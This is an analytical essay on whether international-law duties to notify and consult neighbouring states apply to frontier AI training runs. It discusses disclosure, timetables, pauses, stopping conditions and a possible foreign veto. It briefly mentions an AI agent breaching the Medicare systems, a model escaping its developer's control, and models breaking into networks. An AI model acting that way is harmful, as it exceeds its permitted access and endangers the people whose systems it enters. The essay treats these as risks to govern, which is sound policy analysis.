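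A second defence is ignorance. Pemmaraju recounts that in 1989 the Commission's rapporteur proposed holding a state to these duties only if it knew of the activity or had the means to know. He later proposed presuming such knowledge unless evidence showed otherwise. Developing countries objected, with the Bhopal gas disaster in mind, because they often could not assess the risks of a plant that a foreign corporation controlled. A small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre might say the same, though the United States and China could hardly say it about their own leading laboratories. The Commission treats territory as decisive, so the small country would still be the state of origin. But where two states have jurisdiction over an activity, both must comply, jointly if appropriate, and the host could reasonably ask the company's home government for help.

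If a government accepts that a particular training run carries a significant risk abroad, it cannot consult in good faith unless someone can alter the run. It needs at least the power to obtain information from the developer and to delay the run or attach conditions to it, but it does not have to license every model. Until its legislature grants these powers, it should tell the other government that it lacks them and ask the developer to promise to wait and to consider changes. A voluntary promise might be enough for one run, but it would be a weak basis for a lasting system because the developer could withdraw it.

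### Six duties of the host

The first duty is to give notice. Article 8 places this duty on the government, and Uruguay could not meet it by relying on briefings by the mill companies. The notice would normally go through diplomatic channels, or through a third state if the two governments have no relations. Deciding whom to notify is harder for AI than for a river, because a model that escaped its developer's control could do damage almost anywhere. The host could send a general notice through an international organisation and then consult the governments that asked for talks. The Commission suggests a similar route for exchanging information that might concern many states. If the host later discovers that another state is at risk, it must notify that state too.

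Under Articles 7 and 8, the notice must include enough information for the recipient to judge the danger for itself. A statement that the developer has completed its safety review is not enough. The 1991 convention on cross-border environmental impact assessment, which the Commission cites, is a useful model. It requires an assessment to describe reasonable alternatives, including not going ahead, and to explain the methods of prediction, the underlying assumptions and the gaps in knowledge. These explanations matter especially for a training run, because nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not yet exist. The assessment could give a range for the expected abilities, report how accurate the developer's earlier forecasts were, and compare the plan with a smaller run. The duty to provide information also covers data that becomes available later, such as test results from partway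 through training.

Third, it follows from Pulp Mills that the decision must still be open when foreign states reply. Laboratories commit themselves gradually, by reserving chips, preparing data and carrying out small trial runs, though none of these steps necessarily settles the decision. But if the developer has already promised investors a particular model by a particular month, officials may be unable in practice to change the run, even if the law allows it. The host should therefore start talks while someone with authority can still change the run's size or safeguards.

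The Lac Lanoux and Chagos awards together support a fourth duty, to give a reasoned answer to each proposal. Suppose a foreign government asks the developer to cut a model off from the internet during training. The host could reply that the model needs certain websites for its training tasks and will be able to reach only those. The other government can test that answer and suggest something better. A general assurance such as "We take security seriously" would not satisfy the duty. If fifty governments make the same proposal, one reply is enough.

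Fifth, the host must give foreign interests a reasonable place in the final plan, a requirement from Lac Lanoux that Article 9(3) partly repeats. The Commission recalls a 1927 German decision that weighed the injury to one state against the advantage to the other. On that approach, a host could hardly refuse a cheap precaution against a grave danger, but it could refuse one that would make the project uneconomic. The host could publish its decision with a list of the proposals it had accepted and its reasons for rejecting the others. If it accepted none, its reasons would warrant close scrutiny, though the rejections alone would not prove bad faith.

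The last duty, to treat rivals as seriously as allies, has the weakest legal basis, because the Chagos tribunal compared Britain's two sets of talks but did not require equal treatment. A host may share more technical detail with a government it trusts, but it should listen just as carefully to an equally exposed government with which it has bad relations.

### What the host may keep secret

Developers will resist much of this disclosure, and Article 14 gives them some support. It lets the state of origin withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The last category is worded so loosely that a company could say it covers almost everything about a training run.

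The rest of the article limits that reading. The International Law Commission calls the provision a "narrow exception", and the state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as possible under the circumstances, including a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the harm. The exception applies only to the duties to provide information, so it does not excuse the host from assessing the risk, listening to objections or answering them.

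Some facts about a run help an affected state far more than they help a competitor. The table sorts them on that basis.

| Information | Why an affected state needs it | What a competitor could gain | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned scale in FLOP, and the approximate start and end dates | To know how large a step the run is and when to prepare | A little about the company's strategy | Disclose |
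| Expected capabilities, especially for cyberattacks or biological weapons | To judge which harms are plausible | Some idea of what is achievable | Disclose as ranges |
| Test plans, and the results that would halt the run | To judge whether the developer would notice a danger | Little, unless the test questions leak | Disclose the plan and withhold the questions |
| Security level | To judge whether thieves could take the weights | Nothing useful from a general rating, but details would help an intruder | Disclose an auditor's rating and withhold the design |
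| Measures of algorithmic progress and detailed forecasts | To judge how fast the danger is growing | Possibly a great deal | Show to independent reviewers |
| Code, data recipes and weights | Rarely needed to judge the risk | The means to copy the model | Withhold |

Sharing the information in the top rows can sometimes do harm. A hostile government that knew the exact date and place of a run could use them to plan a theft, so the host could name the month and leave out the building. Reviewers might occasionally need to examine part of the code in the bottom row, for example to confirm that a safeguard exists, but they could do so without giving their government a copy.

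The fifth row is the hardest, and a recent dispute concerns this kind of information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

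Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A foreign government could read the conclusion but not check whether 1.3 or 3 was the better estimate, and the difference would matter to a country deciding how soon to strengthen its defences.

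METR's access was still valuable, because it could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outside reviewers can therefore correct a public account without publishing anyone's methods.

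Consultation between states would need stronger terms than METR had. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. A host that relied on outside reviewers should guarantee their access by law. The host, not the company, should also decide whether information is secret enough to withhold, because Article 14 gives that choice to the state. METR could, however, always disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended significantly on them. A host that withholds information should likewise tell the other government what kind of information it is and how much the assessment depends on it.

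A British parliamentary committee has since asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee responsible for scrutiny.

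This was a request from a legislature to a company, so Article 14 did not govern it. But Byrne's distinction fits the article well, because what a state can disclose "under the circumstances" depends on who will receive the information and how well they will protect it. A host that refused even a confidential briefing would have to explain why confidentiality was not enough protection.

Byrne also thought that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, which is a fair suspicion because White's letter called the material highly commercially sensitive. But the company's other reason is partly about safety. If disclosure helped a rival build dangerous models sooner, consultation would increase the danger it was supposed to reduce. This objection is strongest for algorithmic methods and weak for test plans or a general description of the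 harm.

Where the affected state is a rival, the best arrangement is probably a small group of experts acceptable to both governments, who would read the sensitive material at the developer's offices and answer an agreed list of questions. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention work in roughly this way. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. Ideas are harder to protect than equipment, because an expert who has understood a training method cannot forget it. The governments could therefore choose experts who do not work for AI developers and bar them from doing so for several years afterwards.

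### Four difficult cases

Suppose first that a developer publishes a thorough safety report after training a model. The host state cannot count the report as consultation about the training, because the run is over and the report came from the company. The government could still use it to start talks about release if it sent the report to the affected states before release was decided, since Article 9 allows consultations during an activity as well as before it.

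In the second case, the host briefs its allies several months before the run and tells its rivals nothing. It might argue that allies protect secrets better, which could justify giving them the fuller technical file but not silence towards the rivals. Article 8 requires notice to the states likely to be affected, and a malfunctioning agent could harm hospitals in rival states as well as allied ones. The rivals should receive the general description of the risk and a real chance to reply. If the only danger were theft of the weights, the host would have a better argument for telling a suspected thief very little about how the weights are protected.

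A rival might demand the code and the data recipe, saying that it cannot judge the risk without them. The host may refuse under Article 14, but it may not end the consultation over one excessive demand. It should ask which danger the rival wants to assess and offer another way to assess it, such as test results or a visit by agreed experts. If the rival rejects every substitute and keeps asking for the code, it begins to look more interested in the technology than in the risk. The host could then decide without supplying the code, as long as it had answered the rival's substantive concerns.

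Finally, a foreign state might reject every frontier run, whatever the terms. It may believe in good faith, and perhaps with good evidence, that no existing safeguard is adequate. But under the test in North Sea Continental Shelf, it must be willing to consider changing its position. It could meet that test by explaining what evidence would satisfy it, or by proposing the conditions it finds least bad while still opposing the run. If it refuses to discuss any conditions, the ordinary rule lets the host go ahead after serious talks. Even then, the host must take that state's people into account, as France had to in Lac Lanoux.

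### What the objecting state owes

Good faith also binds the state that complains. Under Article 11, a state that has received no notice must give documented grounds for its concern. The Commission asks for "more than a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension", partly because the host may have to suspend its plans. A government could cite published tests of an earlier model, a previous accident or the findings of an independent panel. It should not have to predict exactly how the new model would fail, because the developer holds most of the evidence, as Singapore held most of it in the Johor Strait dispute. A reasonable approach is to accept fairly general grounds for a first request and expect more precise objections once the host has supplied its assessment.

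The objecting state should also share what it knows. The Commission notes that an affected state may know better than anyone which parts of its territory are most vulnerable. For AI, these might be an old hospital network or a poorly protected dam. A government would be reluctant to describe such weaknesses to a rival, and Article 14 does not clearly protect it, because the article mentions only the national security of the state of origin. In fairness, the objecting state should also be able to withhold sensitive security details and describe the weakness in general terms.

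The consulted state must also protect the information it receives. The Articles contain no express rule on this, but a government that passed a confidential assessment to its own laboratories would be abusing the procedure and giving the host a strong reason to disclose less next time. The two governments could agree in advance who may read the material.

Article 10 compares the objector's own safety standards with those it demands, but the comparison isn't conclusive and carries little weight against an objector with no frontier laboratories. The objector can strengthen a demand for extra protection by offering to share the cost, for example by paying for tests in its languages or on copies of its government systems. The host must still pay for the basic precautions.

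Article 13 adds a duty for the affected state to inform those of its people who are likely to be affected, and it should do so before replying to a notification. It cannot do this if the whole notification is confidential. The host could avoid the problem by putting the date, the scale and a plain description of the risk in a public document, and the sensitive evidence in a separate file.

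## What foreign states could change in one training run

Suppose a laboratory in State A plans to start a four-month training run on 3 May 2027. State B is A's ally and has no frontier laboratory, but its hospitals and banks depend on A's software. State C is A's rival and trains its own large models. A accepts that the run carries a significant risk abroad, because the laboratory expects the model to be much better than earlier ones at breaking into computer systems. A has the legal power to delay the run or attach conditions to it.

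### From notice to decision

On 1 March, A sends B and C the same description of the risk, along with the planned scale of the run, the expected range of abilities and the test plan. A also sends B a fuller technical file, because it trusts B to keep the file secret. A proposes 60 days for the whole procedure. C protests that this is too short but takes part.

Both governments reply on 22 March. B wants its cyber security agency to have the finished model a few weeks before release, so the agency can find and repair weak points in B's hospitals. C demands the training code and a one-year suspension. It also proposes cutting the model off from the open internet in the later stages of training, citing the Medicare breach.

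Talks begin on 29 March. A refuses to hand over the code and offers test results instead. The laboratory's engineers explain that the model needs certain websites to learn some of its tasks. C's experts suggest using archived copies of those sites, and the laboratory finds that most of the copies work. A and B agree that the laboratory will stop halfway and test a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights. On 23 April, C says it will not give up the one-year suspension, and by 30 April the talks with C have failed.

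A authorises the run the same day, on conditions that include restricted internet access, the halfway test, and a warning to both governments within 24 hours of any serious incident abroad. C has agreed to nothing, but it benefits from the conditions because A must consider C's interests even after talks fail. The run starts on 3 May. On 5 July the testers find that the checkpoint can already break into systems that the laboratory had expected to resist it until the end of training. A tells B and C, the laboratory spends two weeks tightening its controls, and training ends around 17 September, two weeks late.

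C wanted a year's delay and got none before the run started. The run still changed. The most useful information came from a test that nobody could have carried out in March, so a consultation that ended with the decision of 30 April would not have included it.

### Three timetables

The older procedures would have produced very different dates from the same 1 March notice. The table omits the River Uruguay treaty's 30-day opening review. The last column shows how much AI capability would grow between notice and decision if current trends continued.

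| Timetable | Replies due | Earliest decision | Delay to the planned start | Growth meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two periods of 180 days, as in Pulp Mills | 28 August 2027 | 24 February 2028 | 297 days | 9.7 times |
| Six months for a reply, under the 2001 Articles | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2027, or later if anyone asks for talks | At least 121 days | 3.2 times |
| 60 days for everything | 22 March 2027 | 30 April 2027 | None | 1.5 times |

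The growth figures come from an estimate by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They measure progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. They found that it doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days), so over *d* days it grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110), or roughly threefold in 180 days and tenfold in 360. The best public models had reached 27 hours on the team's new tasks. On that trend, their successors would reach about 85 hours after 180 days and 260 hours after 360, or roughly two and six weeks of a person's work.

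Such multiples can mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. But the distortion is mostly below 30 minutes, and frontier models are now far above that. The doubling rate also seems fairly secure. It changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation that ErnestScribbler (2026) tried in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which would put growth over 360 days between 8 and 12 times.

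A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts. If Naam is right, A would lose less from a long consultation than the table suggests. It would still lose far more than Uruguay did, because paper-making hardly changed between 2005 and 2006.

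A's main worry is that others will keep developing AI while its laboratory waits. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If A led C by that much, a delay of 297 days could use up most or all of the lead, so C would have a selfish reason to ask for one.

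However, the loss would probably be smaller than the delay. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This applies to C only to the extent that it copies A. A rival that relied on its own research would gain the full 297 days.

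A could avoid the delay by giving notice earlier. To start on 3 May 2027 after two periods of 180 days, it would have had to notify B and C by 8 May 2026. But the laboratory might not have designed the run by then, and its assessment would have rested on models with about a tenth of the time horizon of those in use when training began. C's engineers could spend months on a forecast that the laboratory had already abandoned. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to take over the work of the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are even roughly right, an assessment written in January that assumed humans would do the research could be obsolete before a 360-day consultation ended.

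Sixty days, by contrast, may be too short. METR spent more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying a single question, so experts who first saw the material on 1 March could not do comparable work by 30 April. The timetable would work for B and C only if they had experts ready, knew the laboratory's earlier models and could continue their review after the decision. A small state with none of these advantages would have to rely on an international body or an ally's experts. A could reasonably insist on 60 days if it helped provide such experts and promised further talks at each checkpoint. Otherwise, C's protest on 1 March would be justified.

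### Which work must wait

In Pulp Mills, the court held, after the mill had opened, that Uruguay should not have authorised even the mill's foundations during the talks. Judge Greenwood would have ruled out only work likely to harm the river. The two approaches lead to different results for a training run, assuming that A owes B and C a standstill at all.

Data-centre construction is the easiest case. It need not stop, because a data centre usually serves many models and customers, so building one does not commit A to this run. If the laboratory were building a hall that made sense only for this project, the prospect of leaving it empty would affect A's decision, and the majority's reasoning about foundations would apply.

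Small experiments should continue too. Laboratories use them to predict how a full-sized model will behave, and B and C need those predictions to judge the risk. A could cap each experiment at, say, one per cent of the main run's FLOP, so that the laboratory can't start the main run and call it an experiment.

The main run would have to wait under the majority's rule. Greenwood might have let it begin, since pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, threatens few people unless someone steals the weights, and the laboratory can delete a half-trained model. But the laboratory would spend much of its budget during the talks, and A would find it harder each week to order a different design. Auditors could enforce the majority's rule by checking the start date against the data centre's records.

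Reinforcement learning comes later, when developers reward the model for completing tasks. The model may now operate software and reach outside systems, so the risk is greater even though this stage may use less computation. A's original notice should cover this stage. Before it begins, A should send B and C the results from the latest checkpoint and give them a short time to comment. Neither Pulp Mills nor the 2001 Articles expressly requires this second pause, but it follows the reasoning in Pulp Mills because the decision is still open and the information is new.

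Internal use is the most neglected stage. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the laboratory use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the auditor could later confirm that the developer used the same model it had tested. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, with an exception for emergencies.

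Under this proposal, training could continue during the wait. annawang argues that developers would have a reason to offer fewer checkpoints for testing if every test stopped training. The proposal resembles Judge ad hoc Vinuesa's distinction between building a mill and operating it, but a model would wait days or weeks, not years. For B and C, a pause before internal use is probably more valuable than an equal pause before pretraining, and it burdens the laboratory less.

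### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic has recently imposed both kinds of pause on itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait longer if necessary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who dates the delay from November to January and says the company wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision.

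Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Both judgements can be right, because the company may lose weeks in the market for its next model while its researchers keep improving their methods with existing models and recover most of the lost time.

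The estimate weakens both C's case for a long suspension and A's case against a short one. If research continues, C gains very little time by delaying one run. A cannot easily argue that six weeks would ruin it when a leading laboratory chose to wait that long. How the laboratory uses the time matters more, because six weeks spent protecting the weights might prevent a theft that would give criminals the model.

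Anthropic's other pause lasts only 14 days but may delay AI progress more. During the pause, the company will not use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic did this throughout the coming period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, or AI far beyond the best human experts, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would postpone it by 126. These figures all depend on one model of a process that has not happened yet, so the comparison between the pauses is more reliable than any single number.

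Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks the company has slowed from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when it should stop the car. B and C object more narrowly that the promise covers only research on future capabilities, so a model could still do other work inside the company during the 14 days. A similar promise from OpenAI might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the agent was researching medical spending.

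### Terms worth asking for

B and C would do best to ask first for terms that help them a lot and burden A little. The table lists those terms first and the ones A is more likely to refuse last.

| Term | Cost to A | Value to B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings within 24 hours | Very low: a contact point and some embarrassment | High: time to disconnect or repair systems |
| Early defensive access | Low for an ally, high for a rival | High: weak points repaired before release |
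| Security standards for the weights | Moderate, but the laboratory also benefits | High: less risk that criminals obtain the model |
| Joint testing at checkpoints | Moderate: several days of delay and some disclosure | High: evidence about the real model |
| Agreed stopping conditions | Potentially very high | Very high, if outsiders can verify them |
| Compensation | Nothing unless harm occurs, then possibly enormous | Useful for limited damage |

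The obvious first change is faster warning of incidents. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a promise to warn within 24 hours would not have delayed the company's work. A could make the same promise to B and C, because a warning that an agent has entered a hospital network reveals almost nothing about how the laboratory trained the agent.

A would be more willing to give early defensive access to its ally, B, than to its rival, C. B could use the model to look for flaws in its own systems for several weeks before criminals had anything comparable. A would fear that C might use the same access to prepare attacks, or for distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of A's. The laboratory could instead search software that C relies on and report any flaws to C. Article 16 of the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from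 Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) gives C some support for requesting this help, because it requires the state of origin to prepare for emergencies in cooperation, where appropriate, with the states likely to be affected.

Stopping conditions need the most careful drafting. If the condition were only "The laboratory will stop if the model is dangerous", the parties would spend July arguing about whether the model was dangerous while training continued. A better condition would name a test, the people who run it and the result that halts training. For example, the run might stop if a checkpoint breaks into a specified defended network without human help, and resume only after the laboratory has shown that it can contain the model. But A would still want the final word on whether the laboratory had shown this. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block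 training but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is still weak.

The standard of liability matters as much as the amount of compensation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei, who wants companies to pay for harm they cause when they fail to exercise reasonable care. Under that standard, a hospital in B would have to prove carelessness from records held in A. The International Law Commission's draft principles on allocating loss favour the victim by recommending that operators pay without proof of fault. They appear in the CBD's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006), prepared for talks on biosafety. A might accept strict liability up to a fixed sum, backed by insurance, while refusing unlimited liability.

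B and C could not use the ordinary duty to consult to get a ban on the run, an indefinite pause or the laboratory's code and weights. They could ask for a smaller model, and A would have to consider the request, but A could refuse if the change removed most of the project's value. They would not gain control over the model's release or the laboratory's next run. A also could not honestly guarantee that no harm would follow, because nobody knows how to guarantee that for a frontier model.

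### If A refuses

Suppose A sends no notice and rejects every request for talks. B and C may have a good legal claim, but they can bring it to court only if A has accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has no such acceptance in force. A claim against either would need a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction or that government's agreement to be sued.

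Even if a court has jurisdiction, a four-month run leaves it little time to act. ITLOS gave Malaysia its interim order 33 days after the request, which would be quick enough. In the mills dispute that ASIL Insights (2010) describes, the International Court of Justice took ten weeks, more than half the length of A's run, to refuse Argentina's request to suspend the mills. It later also refused Uruguay's request for an order against the bridge blockades. The final judgment found Uruguay in breach only for the period before talks collapsed, IPS News reported. If A had started training two weeks before talks ended, B might wait four years for a ruling that A had acted wrongly for those two weeks.

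The fact-finding commission in the 2001 Articles would also come too late to affect the decision to start training. Under Article 19, a state can demand one only after the two sides have failed for six months to agree on how to settle their dispute, and A's laboratory could train the entire model in that time. The commission could still study a later release, and both sides would have to consider its findings in good faith.

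People in B and C might have more success in A's own courts. Under Article 15, states should not discriminate against foreigners who seek protection or redress for harm from a hazardous activity, wherever the harm might occur. But this gives a hospital in C only the same access as a hospital in A, which does not help if A's law provides no way to challenge a training run before damage occurs.

Outside the courts, each state's influence depends on what A needs from it. If B is a profitable market, it could refuse to admit the finished model unless the laboratory accepted testing and incident reporting. The European Commission already has similar powers. C may have no such influence if A's laboratories do not sell there. Threatening to deny market access is also less effective if the laboratory intends to keep the model for its own research, because it would lose no sales.

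Control of chip supply can give a state more leverage. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. If B were in either position, it could threaten A's future runs, but it could not easily stop a run whose chips were already in the data centre. The threat might also make A treat B as an unreliable supplier. If A controls the supply chain, C is vulnerable. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports the American Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as part of an answer to competition from China.

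Reciprocity is C's best argument, because C trains frontier models too. It can offer A notice of its own next run in exchange for notice of A's. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged missile launch notices on similar terms. A can also use C's offer to judge whether C is sincere. If C wants A to wait a year but will not accept even a 60-day wait for its own laboratory, A has good reason to think that C cares more about competing than about reducing risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the American incident channel with China but rejected a pause, so a leading laboratory may be open to reciprocal warnings even if it opposes longer delays. B cannot make this trade because it has no runs to disclose.

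Publicity requires the fewest resources, and a small state can use it. Argentine campaigners put pressure on the mills' lenders, and an AI laboratory's investors and customers may dislike being associated with a refusal to talk. The laboratory's staff may matter more, since those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are hard to replace. But a public complaint needs facts, and most of them stay inside the laboratory while A is silent. B could publish its request and the date A rejected it, then ask precise questions that any responsible developer should be able to answer.

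### What comes from law and what from power

The legal duty affects how B and C may use these kinds of pressure. Any state may do unfriendly things that break no obligation, such as cancelling a summit. A state needs a justification to break an obligation, for example by suspending a trade concession it owes A under a treaty. The articles on state responsibility in CBD's compilation allow an injured state to take proportionate countermeasures to make a state that has broken international law comply. The injured state must first call on the other state to comply and offer to negotiate, and it may not use force. If A owed B consultation and refused it, B could argue that this rule covered the suspension. If the duty to consult does not extend to AI, B would be breaking its treaty obligation to A.

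One way to separate the two kinds of influence is to replace B with State D, a poor country with no chip industry, no frontier laboratory and a negligible market. If A respects the law, D should still receive the notice, because its hospitals are as exposed as anyone's. D should also be able to reply before the decision, get a reasoned answer, and benefit from any precaution that A adopts for everyone, including the two-week pause in July. But the general duty to consult does not entitle D to early defensive access, which B gets because A trusts B and wants something in return.

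C's position in the example depends on both law and power. A might prefer to tell its rival nothing, so if it gives C notice only because it takes the duty seriously, the notice is due to law. If A gives notice because C has promised notice of its own runs, the notice is due largely to C's power, although a legal text may have supplied the form. A's engineers accepted C's proposal about archived websites because it reduced a risk at little cost, not because of threats or bargaining. They might never have heard it without the talks.

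## Whether catastrophic risk should give foreign states a veto

State A trained its model over State C's objection. If the model had then shut down C's hospitals, C could at least have demanded compensation. But the right to demand compensation does not protect C against a model that kills everyone who could bring or judge the claim.

The argument for an exception starts from the difference between ordinary and catastrophic risks. Arbitrators and judges refused to give affected states a veto in disputes about ordinary risks, such as a diverted stream or a polluting mill. They let the state of origin proceed at its own risk, which makes sense only if someone survives to make a claim and money or repairs can put things right. Some harms from AI might have no limit and no remedy. On this argument, a state whose project risks such harms should need the consent of the states it endangers.

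No court has accepted the argument that catastrophic risk gives foreign states a veto. Even Druzin and colleagues, who believe international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, conclude that states must regulate AI, not that other states may veto training runs.

### Ordinary risks and disastrous ones

The leading cases concerned ordinary risks. At worst, Spain feared a dry river, and Argentina worried about fish, farms and tourists. The judges had no reason to consider a danger to whole populations.

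The International Law Commission's 2001 *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* cover activities with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", yet they still let the state of origin go ahead with such activities if consultations fail.

Governments made a similar choice about nuclear power eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, a state that plans a reactor must consult nearby states that it is likely to affect, but it does not need their agreement. A supporter of the exception can reply that every government in Europe survived Chernobyl and could protest afterwards, and that the Commission's experts probably never considered extinction. That is fair, but the exception would then have to be narrower than "disastrous harm", which the existing rule of consultation without a veto already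 covers.

### Two readings of Lac Lanoux

Both sides can cite the award. Supporters of a veto can point to the Arbitral Tribunal's remark that no one had clearly shown that the French works carried an "abnormal risk". The International Law Commission's *International liability for injurious consequences* (1995), a survey of treaties and decisions, suggests that the arbitrators regarded abnormally dangerous activities as a special problem and might have decided differently if Spain had proved such a danger. But the survey is discussing who pays after an accident. A different decision might have made France liable for any accident, however careful it had been, without giving Spain a right to forbid the dam.

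Opponents of a veto can cite the passage on instruments that a state might misuse. The arbitrators observed that this risk had not so far led to a requirement that a state get permission from those it might threaten before possessing such instruments. They are unlikely to have been thinking only of dams, because they had just mentioned military works, and by 1957 three countries had tested nuclear weapons without asking their neighbours.

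The remark about abnormal risk concerns accidents, while the passage on misuse concerns a government that deliberately breaks its word. If C fears that A's government will use the model to attack it, the award is clearly against C. If C fears an accident in which the laboratory loses control of the model, the award leaves more room to argue that C's consent is required. Even then, it helps C little, because the arbitrators wanted clear and convincing evidence before they would accept any requirement of consent, and an unanswered question does not provide that evidence.

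### Harm beyond repair

The claim about repair is the strongest part of the argument. The Commission's survey describes a 1966 accident in which an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a refuelling plane off Spain. Two of the bombs broke open near the village of Palomares and scattered uranium and plutonium, and the United States removed 1,750 tons of soil. Another bomb sank in the Mediterranean, and searchers took 80 days to recover it. The survey concludes that if they had failed, nobody could have measured the damage in money, and the United States could not have met its responsibility by paying compensation and leaving the bomb there.

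Australia made a similar point in 1973, when it asked the International Court of Justice to stop French nuclear tests in the Pacific. It argued that the effects of fallout would be "irremediable by any payment of damages". While the case was pending, the judges ordered France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia, but they never ruled on whether the tests were lawful. Judge Ignacio-Pinto, who dissented, warned that accepting Australia's argument would come close to forbidding states to do anything risky on their own territory, and that any government could then "intervene preventively in the national affairs of other States".

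The order shows that judges can act before irreparable harm occurs, and that they prefer to do so through a temporary court instruction rather than a permanent power for the complaining state. France ignored the instruction and tested in the atmosphere again that year and the next.

A has some reason to be careful, because its own people would die in a global catastrophe too, but it would not bear the whole loss. The United States, for example, has about 4 per cent of the world's population. If its government counted only deaths at home, it would leave out about 96 per cent of the loss, while its companies collected much of the profit. Fear of falling behind a rival could also lead a government to accept a danger that it would refuse if it had no rival.

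### How firm the danger is

The Medicare breach was a bounded harm that engineers could repair. The evidence for unbounded harm, by contrast, consists of arguments about systems that nobody has built and opinions about those arguments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Thirty-eight per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms humans at every task.

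Such a survey measures what researchers believe, not how dangerous AI is. But the belief is common among people who know the technology, and no one has shown it to be wrong. Druzin and colleagues add that most experts who give such warnings say the probability of disaster is unclear, without claiming that disaster is likely, and that this uncertainty is no reason to dismiss the risk.

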